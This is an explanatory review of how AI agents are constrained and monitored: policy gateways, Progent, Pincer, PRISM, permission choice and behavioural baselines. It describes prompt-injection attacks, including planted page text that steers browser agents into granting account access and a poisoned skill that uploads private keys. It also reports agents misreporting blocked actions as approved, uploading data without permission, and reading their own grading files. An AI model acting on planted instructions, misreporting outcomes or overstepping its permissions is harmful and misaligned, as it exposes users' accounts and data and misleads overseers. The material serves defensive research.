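Shivakumar and colleagues also prove that certain changes to a policy keep every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. In a test with 51 changes, their checks certified all 21 that kept every old sequence and none of the 30 that did not. They wrote the test cases themselves and do not present them as typical of real changes. A change that passes the checks can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two passes but permits a second email.

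The proofs assume that calls run one at a time, so they don't cover the three simultaneous transfers. They also assume that several components are correct, including the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools, the tools themselves and the directory. Most importantly, they cannot show that the policy expresses what the company wants. Without the rule about `Sanitize`, for instance, Agenra would let the agent send Alice unrelated public text.

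Shivakumar and colleagues offer some evidence about policy mistakes, a subject Rashidi found neglected. They made 67 systematic alterations to policies. Five of the altered policies permitted something they should not have, 22 blocked useful work and two did both. Seven were not valid policies, and the analysis results for the other 31 did not change. In this sample, mistakes that blocked useful work were more common than mistakes that permitted too much, as one would hope under default deny.

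### Where to enforce the rules

AgentCore and Agenra both check calls between the agent and its tools. The receiving service, the operating system and the programming language can also enforce rules, and each has access to different information.

| Enforcement point | Information available there | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | caller, tool, arguments and, if stored, earlier calls | calls that take another route; effects that a tool does not declare |
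| Receiving service | the request about to take effect and the service's own records | the user's task, unless someone passes it on; actions at other services |
| Operating system | files, processes and network connections | what the data mean, such as whether a manager approved a payment |
| Programming language | the whole program that the agent wrote, before it runs | anything outside that language |

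According to AWS, AgentCore enforces rules on tool traffic routed through its gateway, so it would not cover an agent's direct connection to the bank. A gateway also relies on accurate descriptions of tools. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a tool performed more deletions than its description declared, and Agenra did not block the extra deletion.

The operating system can close the first gap by allowing the agent's process to connect only to the gateway. It can also confine the agent to one folder, whatever program the agent runs. But it cannot distinguish a payment of $1,840 from one of $60,000, because both are encrypted traffic to the same address. Some coding agents instead compare each command with a list of forbidden ones. There are usually many ways to write a command that has the same effect, and the list has to anticipate all of them. Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 such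 lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) moves the check into the programming language. The agent writes a short Haskell program instead of making one tool call at a time. Every value in Haskell has a type that identifies what kind of value it is, and a computation's type also limits what it may do to the outside world. A type checker examines the program before it runs. If the program breaks the policy, the checker rejects it and returns the error to the model, which tries again.

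Their first example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of the type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP. An entry the model made up has the wrong type, so the program never runs. A company could protect payments the same way, with a payment function that accepts only an `ApprovedInvoice`, which only the approval function can create.

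This approach lets the agent sort, filter and combine data freely, which a fixed set of tools makes difficult. It also handles delegation well, because a sub-agent must follow the policy of the agent that started it, and the parent can make that policy stricter but not looser. However, the guarantee holds only if the developers write the entire application in the same language, including the code that runs the agent and handles retries. A company with an existing agent in Python would have to rebuild it.

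Little evidence shows which enforcement point works best. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark. The invoice company would probably do best to combine a gateway that checks payments with operating-system rules that keep the agent from bypassing it. If the bank offers its own checks, the company should use them as well.

### An experiment with browser agents

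The receiving service is especially important for a browser agent, because the agent acts in a browser where its user is already signed in. The service receives a valid request from the user's session and cannot determine whether the user wanted it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested what happens when an agent reads a page with planted text that steers it towards granting access. In one scenario, the agent approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other, it registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The user had not named either action in the task.

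The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and all sites were on a server that Hossen controlled. Without any protection, the unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 attack runs. Hossen then tried an instruction telling the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that it should not trust text on pages. The alternative was a check at the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the approvals that the user's task authorised, and it rejected everything else. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the account-access scenario.

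| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate approvals completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With only ten runs, the true success rate of attacks under the instruction could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The success rate also depended on the pages. Only one attack in ten succeeded on a version whose markup labelled the planted text as untrusted and whose consent screen used standard wording. A company that tested the instruction only on those pages would have thought it a strong defence.

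Across both models and both scenarios, the service rejected the request in all 70 attack runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the task had named it. No attack could have succeeded, because the attack tasks authorised no approvals and the checked page was the only way to complete one. It is more informative that the agent sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, which shows that the model was as easy to mislead as before and that the check stopped the attacks.

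In a harder case, the task authorised access to one account but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the service rejected each one. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing. If the list had contained only the third party's name and not the account, the service would have accepted Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong approvals.

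The agents often tried again after a rejection, sending 103 requests in the 70 runs. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs about account access, the agent's final report listed the approval as a next step for the user. A user who followed that advice would complete the attack. In two other blocked runs, the report wrongly stated that the access had been approved. Hossen therefore recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly instead of through the agent's summary.

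The check also depends on a correct list of authorised approvals. In the experiment, the list came either from Hossen's own configuration or from a simple program that recognised two forms of task. A request such as "complete any pending setup tasks" produced an empty list, so the service would have blocked the setup even on a legitimate page. None of the 73 legitimate runs included such a request. Real users often leave details to the agent, and a program that turned their requests into rules, as Progent and similar systems try to do, would sometimes block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user did not.

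## Deriving an agent's rules from its task or its past use

The invoice agent's policy has to cover every task the agent may receive, so for most tasks it allows more than the agent needs. If Dana asks whether invoice 2291 has arrived, the agent needs only `fetch_invoice` for that one invoice, but the policy also lets it ask for approvals and schedule payments. An instruction hidden in the invoice could lead the agent to use any of these permissions.

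Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a policy written for a single task has the opposite fault of being too narrow for any other task. People ask for too many different things for the company to write a separate policy for each request. Some facts that a good rule needs, such as the payee on invoice 2291, also become known only during the run. Software therefore has to derive the rules from the task or from a record of past use.

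### How Progent turns a task into a policy

Progent has a language model write the policy and a conventional program control how the policy may change. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the user's request and the list of tools and drafts a policy. It has not yet read any outside material, so a planted instruction cannot influence the draft.
2. Progent checks each tool call against the current policy, with default deny.
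3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so text planted in the result has no effect on this decision.
4. If an update may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker can influence this step.
5. A solver compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval.

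The last step uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values make a logical formula true. For each tool, it looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and an expansion otherwise. An attacker may fool the model that writes the rules, but the solver takes only the rules as input.

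Suppose Dana asks the invoice agent to process invoice 2291. The first draft allows `fetch_invoice`, `match_order` and `request_approval` for this invoice only. It allows `schedule_payment` for any payee and any amount up to $5,000, because Dana specified neither. The table shows three possible updates.

| Proposed update | Call that only the new policy allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice names Halden Paper and $1,840, so limit `schedule_payment` to that payee and amount | none | narrowing, applied automatically |
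| Part of order 7714 appears on invoice 2290, so also allow `fetch_invoice` for 2290 | `fetch_invoice` for invoice 2290 | expansion, needs approval |
| Allow `fetch_invoice` for 2290 and remove `schedule_payment` | `fetch_invoice` for invoice 2290 | expansion, needs approval |

The third update both adds and removes calls. It counts as an expansion because, under Shi and colleagues' formal definition, a single newly allowed call is enough. Without this rule, an attacker could gain a dangerous permission by giving up a harmless one. Their overview is less clear on this case, since it describes an expansion as an update that makes the set of allowed calls strictly larger. In the published algorithm, the old policy stays in force until someone approves the new one, so the removal of `schedule_payment` has to wait too.

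Between approvals, the set of calls the agent may make can therefore shrink but never grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An automatic update can still be unsafe. If a dishonest supplier's invoice names the wrong payee, the first update in the table would limit payments to that payee, and the solver would correctly classify this as a narrowing because the first draft already allowed the payment. To prevent it, the company would need a rule that takes the payee from its own supplier directory, as in the Agenra example.

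Narrowing permissions automatically can also stop legitimate work. If the model misreads $1,840 as $1,480, Progent blocks the correct payment, and restoring the permission counts as an expansion.

The company can also give Progent fixed rules that apply to every task, and a policy drafted by the model cannot permit what a fixed rule forbids. A fixed rule against payments above $5,000 would hold whatever the model writes. The company should also change Progent's default error message, which includes the reason for a block and a request to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish harmless tasks but encourages the payment splitting described earlier.

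### Progent's results and the cost of approval

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB) it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies, and Progent accepted every expansion automatically, so these results did not depend on a careful reviewer.

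Attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, raised the attack success rate only slightly. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task requires.

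They then compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

- **No updates.** The first draft stayed in force for the whole run. Attack success was 2.5%, and task completion was about the same as without Progent.
- **Accept everything.** Task completion was higher than with a fixed draft, and attack success fell to 1.0%.
- **Apply narrowings and reject expansions.** Attack success was slightly lower still, the best of the three automatic settings.
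- **Human review of the first draft and every expansion.** No attack succeeded.

For the last two settings, the paper discusses security but not task completion. Rejecting every expansion must prevent the agent from finishing some tasks, though. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the first draft of the rules can allow little more than finding the email, because Progent doesn't yet have the contents of the list.

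The perfect result under human review also depends on an ideal reviewer. Shi and colleagues modelled a person who never allows money transfers without restricting the recipient and rejects every malicious address. The invoice company's busy manager, who approves requests without reading them, would do worse.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which keeps the reviewer's workload low. The share of tasks that need approval could be higher, because one task can involve several updates. If every task involved ten updates and each had a 6% chance of being an expansion, 46% of tasks would need at least one approval. The AgentDojo tests used a fixed rule that allowed harmless read-only tools in every task, which may have reduced the number of expansions.

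### Mining rules from logs

Policy mining derives rules from a log of past access. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes the aim as a small set of simple rules that permits the access in the log and as little else as possible. The mining algorithm also receives the attributes of users and resources, such as a person's department or a file's sensitivity. Finding the best set of rules is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, so mining algorithms look for a good set instead. One common approach, seed-based generalisation, starts with a rule that matches a single logged call and loosens its conditions so that it covers more of the log.

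Suppose the company ran the invoice agent for three months before it wrote any policy. In that period the agent could also call `read_payroll`, and its log contains these calls:

| Date | Call | Type of payee or file | Payee's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | `schedule_payment` to Halden Paper | supplier | US |
| 11 March | `schedule_payment` to Brook Tools | supplier | US |
| 2 April | `schedule_payment` to Halden Paper | supplier | US |
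| 3 April | `read_payroll` for March | payroll file | |
| 6 May | `schedule_payment` to Brook Tools | supplier | US |
| 7 May | `read_payroll` for April | payroll file | |

The miner might start from the payment of 4 March, with a rule that allows a payment if the payee is named Halden Paper, is a supplier and is in the US. If the miner drops the name, the rule covers all four payments. It also allows payments to US suppliers that the agent has never paid, which is useful because new US suppliers don't need new rules. The miner could drop the country as well, but then the rule would allow foreign payments, and the log contains none. The log doesn't show whether the company forbids foreign payments or hasn't needed to make any.

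If the miner keeps the country, the finished policy has two rules. The agent may pay US suppliers, and it may read payroll files. Both rules fit the log perfectly, but the policy makes two mistakes:

- In December the company has to pay its annual insurance premium. The payee's type is "insurer", so the gateway blocks a legitimate payment.
- The agent read the payroll files only to find out which manager approves invoices. It could have used the staff directory, but the policy still gives it access to everyone's salary.

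A log covering a full year would fix the first mistake but not the second. It might even add more access that the agent used once but never needed.

Kumar and colleagues regard logs as a record of the policy in force, including manual changes and old settings that nobody documented. Their program, LANTERN, is meant to let managers compare that policy with what they intended. A language model writes the code that reads the log files, a conventional algorithm mines the rules, and a language model explains them in plain English. A manager who reads that the invoice agent may open every payroll file will probably object. The missing insurance payment is harder to spot because it isn't in the list of permissions.

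Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found both kinds of mistake when they mined roles from the call records of agents on three benchmarks. With every tool available, the agents completed 79.4% of their tasks. With the tools that a standard role-mining method selected, they completed only 64.2%. Yet an attacker who took control of one tool could still reach up to 58.6% of the high-risk tools. The method had removed necessary tools that the agents rarely called and kept dangerous ones that they called often. (Agent-Sentry, which a later section covers, instead learns bounds from past runs as a whole.)

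### Pincer: past access together with past requests

A mined rule doesn't record why the agent needed access. In the log above, the agent read payroll files while it processed invoices, but the mined rule would let it read them during any task. *Pincer*, by Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), records each past access with the request that led to it.

Pincer controls which files a coding agent can open. A second language model, the "digital twin", approves or denies each of the agent's requests on the user's behalf. The twin has a history of the user's past prompts, and Pincer uses the agent's tool-call logs to add which files the agent used for each one. For the prompt "Summarize my tax documents", for example, the history might list two files in the tax folder. When the user gives a similar prompt later, the twin can infer that the agent needs files from that folder but not the project's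 passwords. The permission ends with the task, so old permissions don't accumulate.

Rathee and colleagues argue that a policy written when the request arrives works poorly for long, open-ended tasks, because the agent's needs become clear only as it works. The twin therefore decides whether to allow access to a particular file when the agent asks for it.

Using logs in this way creates a new vulnerability, because attackers can choose file names. Suppose an attacker adds a file called `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a software project that the user shares with others. When the user next asks for a summary of tax documents, the agent may request this file, and the name makes the request look reasonable. Pincer therefore replaces each part of a file's path with a code generated from a secret key. The codes still reveal whether two files are in the same folder and whether the agent has used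 a file before, but the name can no longer influence the twin. An ordinary hash, a fixed code computed from the text, would offer less protection, because the hashes of common words may have appeared in a language model's training data.

The twin grants access only if it votes yes three times:

1. The first vote uses the user's prompts and past approvals, plus the coded record of past access.
2. The second vote also uses the contents of the file and the agent's reason for wanting it. This allows rules such as "only files without passwords", but the contents may include planted instructions.
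3. The third vote leaves out the contents and the reason, and adds a policy that the twin drafted at the start of the session. This makes it harder for an attacker to widen the task step by step.

Rathee and colleagues prove that Pincer never grants a request that the first vote would have rejected. This follows directly from requiring all three votes to approve a request. The proof does not show that the first vote is right.

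The tests of Pincer used two invented users, a software developer and a litigator, whose files and past prompts were generated with language models. The table covers only the cases in which the agent requested the file the test was about.

| System | Developer: harmful requests granted | Developer: useful requests granted | Litigator: harmful requests granted | Litigator: useful requests granted |
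|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges requests without a history | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
| Model that judges requests with an unprotected history | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| Fixed policy drafted at the start | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

Access to the user's history did not by itself make the judge safer. The judge with an unprotected history granted more harmful requests than the one without any history, for both users. Such a judge also keeps notes that planted text can corrupt, and the corrupted notes then affect later decisions. Pincer did much better, but it still granted more than a quarter of the harmful requests in the developer's case and refused about one useful request in ten. (The two users' results are not directly comparable because the tests used a different language model for each.)

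Pincer also used two to three times as many tokens as the other defences, which themselves used roughly two to five times as many as the unprotected agent. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce Pincer's token use by summarising the twin's history and letting the agent request several files at once.

### PRISM: experiments for an agent without a history

A new agent has no log from which to derive rules, so Luo and colleagues find out which tools it needs by experiment. PRISM runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can be reset after each run, and removes tools to see whether the agent can still complete the task. A tool's necessity is the probability of success with the tool minus the probability of success without it, with the other tools unchanged.

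In one example, an assistant had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With all 47 of its tools, it succeeded in 93% of runs.

| Tool removed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| `cloud.read_file` | 5% |
| `tracker.create_issue` | 8% |
| `terminal.execute` | no change beyond random variation |

The assistant had used `terminal.execute` to search the logs in 31% of its unrestricted runs, so a frequency-based method classed the tool as necessary. Without the tool, the assistant finished the task by reading a copy of the logs in cloud storage. Removing `terminal.execute` matters for security because tools that can run commands are riskier than the others.

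With 47 tools there are about 140 trillion possible combinations, too many to test. PRISM therefore does 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark and uses them to train a model that predicts success for untried combinations. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with a fixed set of tools, and assigns a new task to a role from its description alone. If PRISM cannot determine which of two roles fits, the agent gets only the tools the roles share, and the user has to confirm any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

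Across the three benchmarks, PRISM reduced the average number of available tools from 45.7 to 9.9, while task completion fell from 79.4% to 78.2%. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from one compromised tool fell to 15.9% with PRISM, compared with 33.8% under Progent.

In comparing PRISM with Progent, Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policies by hand for each type of task and did not test a model that drafts and updates them. In AgentDojo's attack cases, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 20.5% of cases under these policies and in 6.1% under PRISM. Shi and colleagues report a much lower figure for Progent, 1.0%, but the two studies used different policies, models and measures of success.

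PRISM's predictions were right 88.7% of the time when it removed one or two tools, but only 81.4% when it removed most of them, as a strict policy would. Luo and colleagues also warn that their simulated tools return less varied results than real ones, so a tool may seem unnecessary in the sandbox but be needed in practice. The invoice company would have the same problem as with its log. If no test invoice came from an insurer or contained a wrong quantity, PRISM could remove a tool that the agent needs only in those cases. PRISM also selects whole tools without limiting their arguments, so the company would still have to write the $5,000 limit itself.

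PRISM offers the administrator several sets of tools for each role. In the bug report example, one set let the assistant comment on an existing report but not create a new one. More than one set was good enough in the experiments, so the administrator chose between them according to the team's conventions.

### When there is no single smallest permission

Least privilege is usually understood to mean that each task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. This is not always true. Suppose the invoice agent only has to read invoice 2291, and the accounting software offers two permissions that would let it do so:

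| Permission | What the agent could read | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices.manage` | all invoices | all invoices |
| `finance.read` | all invoices, payroll and bank statements | nothing |

An attacker who controls the agent could alter invoices only with the first permission and read everyone's salary only with the second.

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) measured how often this problem occurs in the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. A grant is one or more permissions, and Xu calls it smaller than another grant only if the other allows everything it does and more. A grant is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller grant would be. By this definition, both permissions in the table are minimal.

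For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and related services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on how the program signs in. For Google's services the share was 3.2%, which Xu links to Google's more finely divided permissions. Xu constructed the tasks by grouping related operations, so the figures describe the permission tables, not how often a working agent encounters such tasks.

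Two Graph permissions are each minimal for the task of listing and creating permission grants for applications. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints (the individual addresses at which a program can request an operation), and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches 11. The second is not formally smaller, because at least one of its 11 endpoints is not among the other's 355. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4 by how much privilege they carry, and it rates both of these 4. An administrator would have no reason to prefer either permission from the ratings alone, but would probably choose the second after seeing the endpoint counts.

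Microsoft's scale gave the same rating to 67.4% of such pairs in one of the two main ways of signing in, and to 74.4% in the other. But it also gave the same rating to about 61% of pairs in which one grant was clearly smaller, so most of the problem is that a four-level scale is coarse.

Counting endpoints also has limits, because a grant that reaches fewer endpoints can do more damage to data. A program that manages application registrations can use either a grant that reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change data, or one that reaches 297, 20 of which change data. Xu compared such pairs by the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services and whether the grant includes administrative functions. One grant was smaller by at least one measure and larger by another in 28.7% of the Google pairs, and in 15.7% and 23.4% of the Graph pairs in the two main modes.

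### What the approver should see

A program that calculates a single minimal set of permissions for a task may therefore hide a choice between different risks. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the invoice agent, the approver should see both rows of the table above and decide whether altered invoices or leaked salaries would be worse for the company.

Progent would at least bring such a choice to someone's attention. Its solver also compares sets of allowed calls, so it treats a switch from one minimal grant to another as an expansion in either direction. The approval request should list both what the agent would gain and what it would lose. A manager who saw only that the agent would be able to read payroll files would probably refuse, without learning that it would also lose the ability to change invoices.

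The company should not leave the choice of grant to the agent. Xu had six language models choose among minimal and larger grants, all sufficient for the task. They chose a minimal one 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of their choices another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, showing the models how many operations each grant allowed, as well as its name, raised the share of choices with the fewest operations from 54.6% to 79.9%. In the best result of *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labels combined with an instruction raised the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

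People would probably also choose better with this information, but only if they have time to read it. The company should therefore choose between `invoices.manage` and `finance.read` once, when it sets up the agent, rather than ask a manager during each run. Whoever decides should be responsible for the payroll data as well as the invoices, since either could be at risk. The software's vendor could remove the dilemma by adding a permission that only allows reading invoices. Xu notes that a vendor could in principle do this for every such pair, although some of the new permissions would combine unrelated services, and few vendors would want to offer those.

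## How an agent's baseline differs from a human's, and what to record

Many companies already compare employees' current activity with their past activity to catch misuse that breaks no rule. Some of these signals also work for agents, but others would raise an alarm whenever an agent did its job.

### Behaviour analytics for employees

Vendors call this kind of software user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). It reads sign-in records and activity logs, builds a profile of each person and flags departures from it. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, the Sentinel service compares an action with the user's own history, with the behaviour of peers and with the rest of the organisation. It also uses location and device. Microsoft builds these baselines from between 10 days and six months of activity.

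Suppose Dana works from 8 to 6 in Ohio, uses the accounting system and email, and downloads about 30 files a day. Then someone signs in with her password at 3 a.m. from another country and downloads 4,000 customer records. The hour, place and volume differ from her usual pattern. Comparing her with her peers helps in less obvious cases. If Dana opens the tax archive for the first time in April, and the other accounts clerks do the same that week, there is little reason to worry.

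The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally, so a monitor can find break-ins by looking for abnormal use. In her model, each log record contains a subject, an action and an object, along with any error, the resources used and the time. A profile describes how a subject normally acts on an object, for example how often a user signs in at each hour of the day.

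Denning's subjects could be programs as well as people. She expected a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, to use the processor or read and write data differently from the genuine program. An agent that follows a prompt injection is similar, because it is a program with valid permissions carrying out someone else's instructions.

### Which signals still work for an agent

| Signal | Employee | Agent |
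|---|---|---|
| Time of day | activity at 3 a.m. is unusual for most people | means little unless the agent runs on a schedule |
| Location | a sign-in from a new country may mean a stolen password | the agent doesn't travel, but a call from an unknown server may mean a stolen credential |
| Speed | dozens of services within seconds suggest a script | normal within a single run |
| Resources | a first visit to the payroll system deserves a look | still useful |
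| Recipients | a first message to an outside address may be a leak | still useful |
| Data volume | a large download may be theft | still useful if compared with the amount of work |

The points about time and speed come from TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. Its author is a field security chief at Exabeam, which sells behaviour analytics and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Simon Hunt, product chief at Securonix, which also sells such software, still lists unusual operating times as a warning sign.

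Whether an agent has working hours depends on what starts it. If the invoice agent runs whenever an invoice arrives, it has none. An agent that reconciles accounts every night at 2 a.m. does, so a run at noon would be odd. For both agents, it would be better to check whether each run has a recorded trigger, such as a schedule entry, an incoming invoice or a request from Dana, because a run without one is suspicious at any hour.

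The company should also compare the number of payments with the number of incoming invoices, which means recording both. Sixty payments in a day are normal if sixty invoices arrived that day but alarming if only ten did.

New resources and recipients remain useful signs of unusual behavior because an agent with a fixed job has few reasons to need them. TechRadar gives the example of a finance agent, which normally uses the accounting system but may have no normal use for a human resources platform. Hunt lists unfamiliar document repositories, rarely used tools and unusually large retrievals as signs.

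An unusual recipient can reveal a problem even when there is no attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a series of disclosures that OpenAI began in September 2026. An agent had already retrieved the correct data, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without permission because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. If the agent had never used that site before, a list of its past recipients would have been enough to flag the upload.

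### Are agents more predictable than people?

A baseline is most useful when normal behaviour varies little, and sources disagree about whether this is true of agents. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an unsigned account that draws on Salesforce's monitoring of agents on its platform, says agents are more constrained and predictable than people because a company typically builds an agent's logic for one deployment. It concludes that agent baselines produce fewer false alarms than user baselines alone, but gives no false-positive rates for either. Hunt similarly expects an agent that summarises documents for one team to settle into a pattern of familiar files, users and tools.

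Other sources emphasise how much an agent's behaviour varies. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, says agents produce different output each time they receive the same input. Darktrace's *When guardrails break* warns that the same input may lead to different outcomes. Exabeam's *Why AI agents behave like insiders in the agentic enterprise* lists predictable behaviour among the assumptions that agents break.

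Darktrace, Exabeam and Securonix all sell behavioural detection, but they recommend it for opposite reasons. Hunt argues that agents have patterns, so departures will be visible, while Darktrace argues that agents are unpredictable, so fixed controls are not enough. But unpredictability also makes behavioural detection harder, because the baseline has to tolerate more variation. ARMO, which also sells security software, warns that real threats go unnoticed if a baseline is too loose.

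To measure the variation, Bühler and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, three times on each of 77 tasks with each of three language models. They recorded the commands, files and hosts (the computers the agent contacted) for each run, then calculated how similar the runs were.

The calculation uses proportions, so two runs with the same proportions have a similarity of 1 even if one makes twice as many lookups. Suppose one run makes 10 of its 12 lookups at the database Crossref and 2 at OpenAlex, while another makes 6 at each. The calculation adds up the smaller of the two runs' shares for each database, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and divides that by the sum of the larger shares, 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3. The similarity is therefore 0.5. The final score averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

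With GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. When one or two of the three runs came from another task, the average was 0.30. Across all three models, runs of a single task were more similar to each other than runs in the mixed set were in 92.2% of comparisons.

These results support both sides of the dispute. Repeated runs of the same task differed considerably. In a task to find invented entries in a bibliography, for example, all three runs with one model passed every test, but one ran the download program `curl` 32 times and tried two web search engines, which the other two never did. Yet runs of the same task usually had enough in common to distinguish them from runs of a different task.

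The test was fairly easy, though, because Bühler and colleagues paired each task with the one whose instructions differed most from its own. A hijacked run of the invoice agent might contain all the usual steps plus one bad payment, which would be much harder to distinguish from a normal run. They also used only one agent program and did not compare it with people, so their results don't show whether agents or people are more predictable.

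Regular behaviour can also be undesirable. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 16 of them, the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, and in six of those 16 it read the files used to grade its work. A company that treated every successful run as normal would include this behaviour in its baseline.

### Metrics for each type of agent

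AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends starting with general categories, such as call rate, data volume and error count, and then choosing metrics that suit the agent. The table gives its suggestions for three types of agent. The last column adds examples of what an unusual value might mean.

| Agent | Suggested metrics | Possible meaning of an unusual value |
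|---|---|---|
| Customer support | outgoing emails; retrievals across customers | one customer's data is going to another |
| Coding | saved code changes; commands run | a planted instruction is making the agent run extra commands |
| Data analysis | queries; joins across tables | someone is using the agent to copy a database |

AWS also suggests tracking how often an agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it refers a case to a person. For the invoice agent, the last would be the share of invoices it sends back to a manager with a question. A sudden fall in that share could mean that the agent has stopped checking quantities.

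AWS warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed attacks. Suppose the company sets a limit of 500 tool calls a day for every agent. A coding agent that normally makes 2,000 calls a day would exceed it every day. The invoice agent normally makes 80 calls a day, four for each of 20 invoices. Fifty fraudulent payments, each with its own approval request, would add 100 calls, more than doubling the agent's activity but leaving it far below the limit.

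A metric chosen for one agent can also measure the wrong thing. According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, Salesforce tried scoring the complexity of database queries, on the theory that complicated queries might be malicious. But the scores reflected how the agents were designed, since agents write their own queries. AWS's suggestion to count joins could have the same problem, because a new model might write queries differently.

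The account recommends measuring what data an agent reaches, both in depth, such as access to personal or rarely used fields, and in breadth, such as the number of different tables and records. These measures are closer to the harm the company wants to prevent, because stealing a customer database requires reading many customer records however the agent writes the query.

### Where to record an agent's behaviour

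All these metrics depend on what the company records, whether at the gateway, inside the agent's own software or in the operating system. Bühler and colleagues illustrate the difference between records from these three places with an attack on a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent uses for a certain kind of work. An attacker adds an instruction to run a script, `sync_cache.sh`, which uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check that the user expects. The table compares records of this attack with those of an ordinary payment.

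| Place | Payment of $1,840 | Script that steals keys |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | caller, tool, payee, amount and the bank's reply | name of the script and its result, if the command goes through the gateway |
| Inside the agent | the same call, plus the task and the model's messages | name of the script and its result |
| Operating system | an encrypted connection to the bank | the program that opened the key file and the server it contacted |

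The agent's software can record the most about why the agent made a call, but some model providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so the log may contain actions without reasons. It also records each tool call as a single event. In the bibliography task, the log shows one action for a piece of code the agent wrote, but the operating system recorded 35 connections to Crossref while that code ran.

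### AgentSight: linking intent to effects

To judge an action, an investigator often needs to know both what the agent was trying to do and what happened on the computer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between the two the semantic gap. A log inside the agent may show that a script ran successfully but not what the script did. The operating system may record a program writing to a file, but that record looks the same whether the agent is fixing a bug or installing a back door.

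AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent's code:

1. It captures the messages between the agent and the language model, at the point on the agent's computer where they are not encrypted.
2. It records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make.
3. It links a message to an action if the agent or one of its subprograms performed the action, if the action followed within a fraction of a second, or if a file name, address or command from the message appears in the action.
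4. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent then sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. A single staged attack can't establish a detection rate or false-positive rate. The second model may also be a weakness, since Bühler and colleagues note that planted text in tool results can mislead a model that reads such records.

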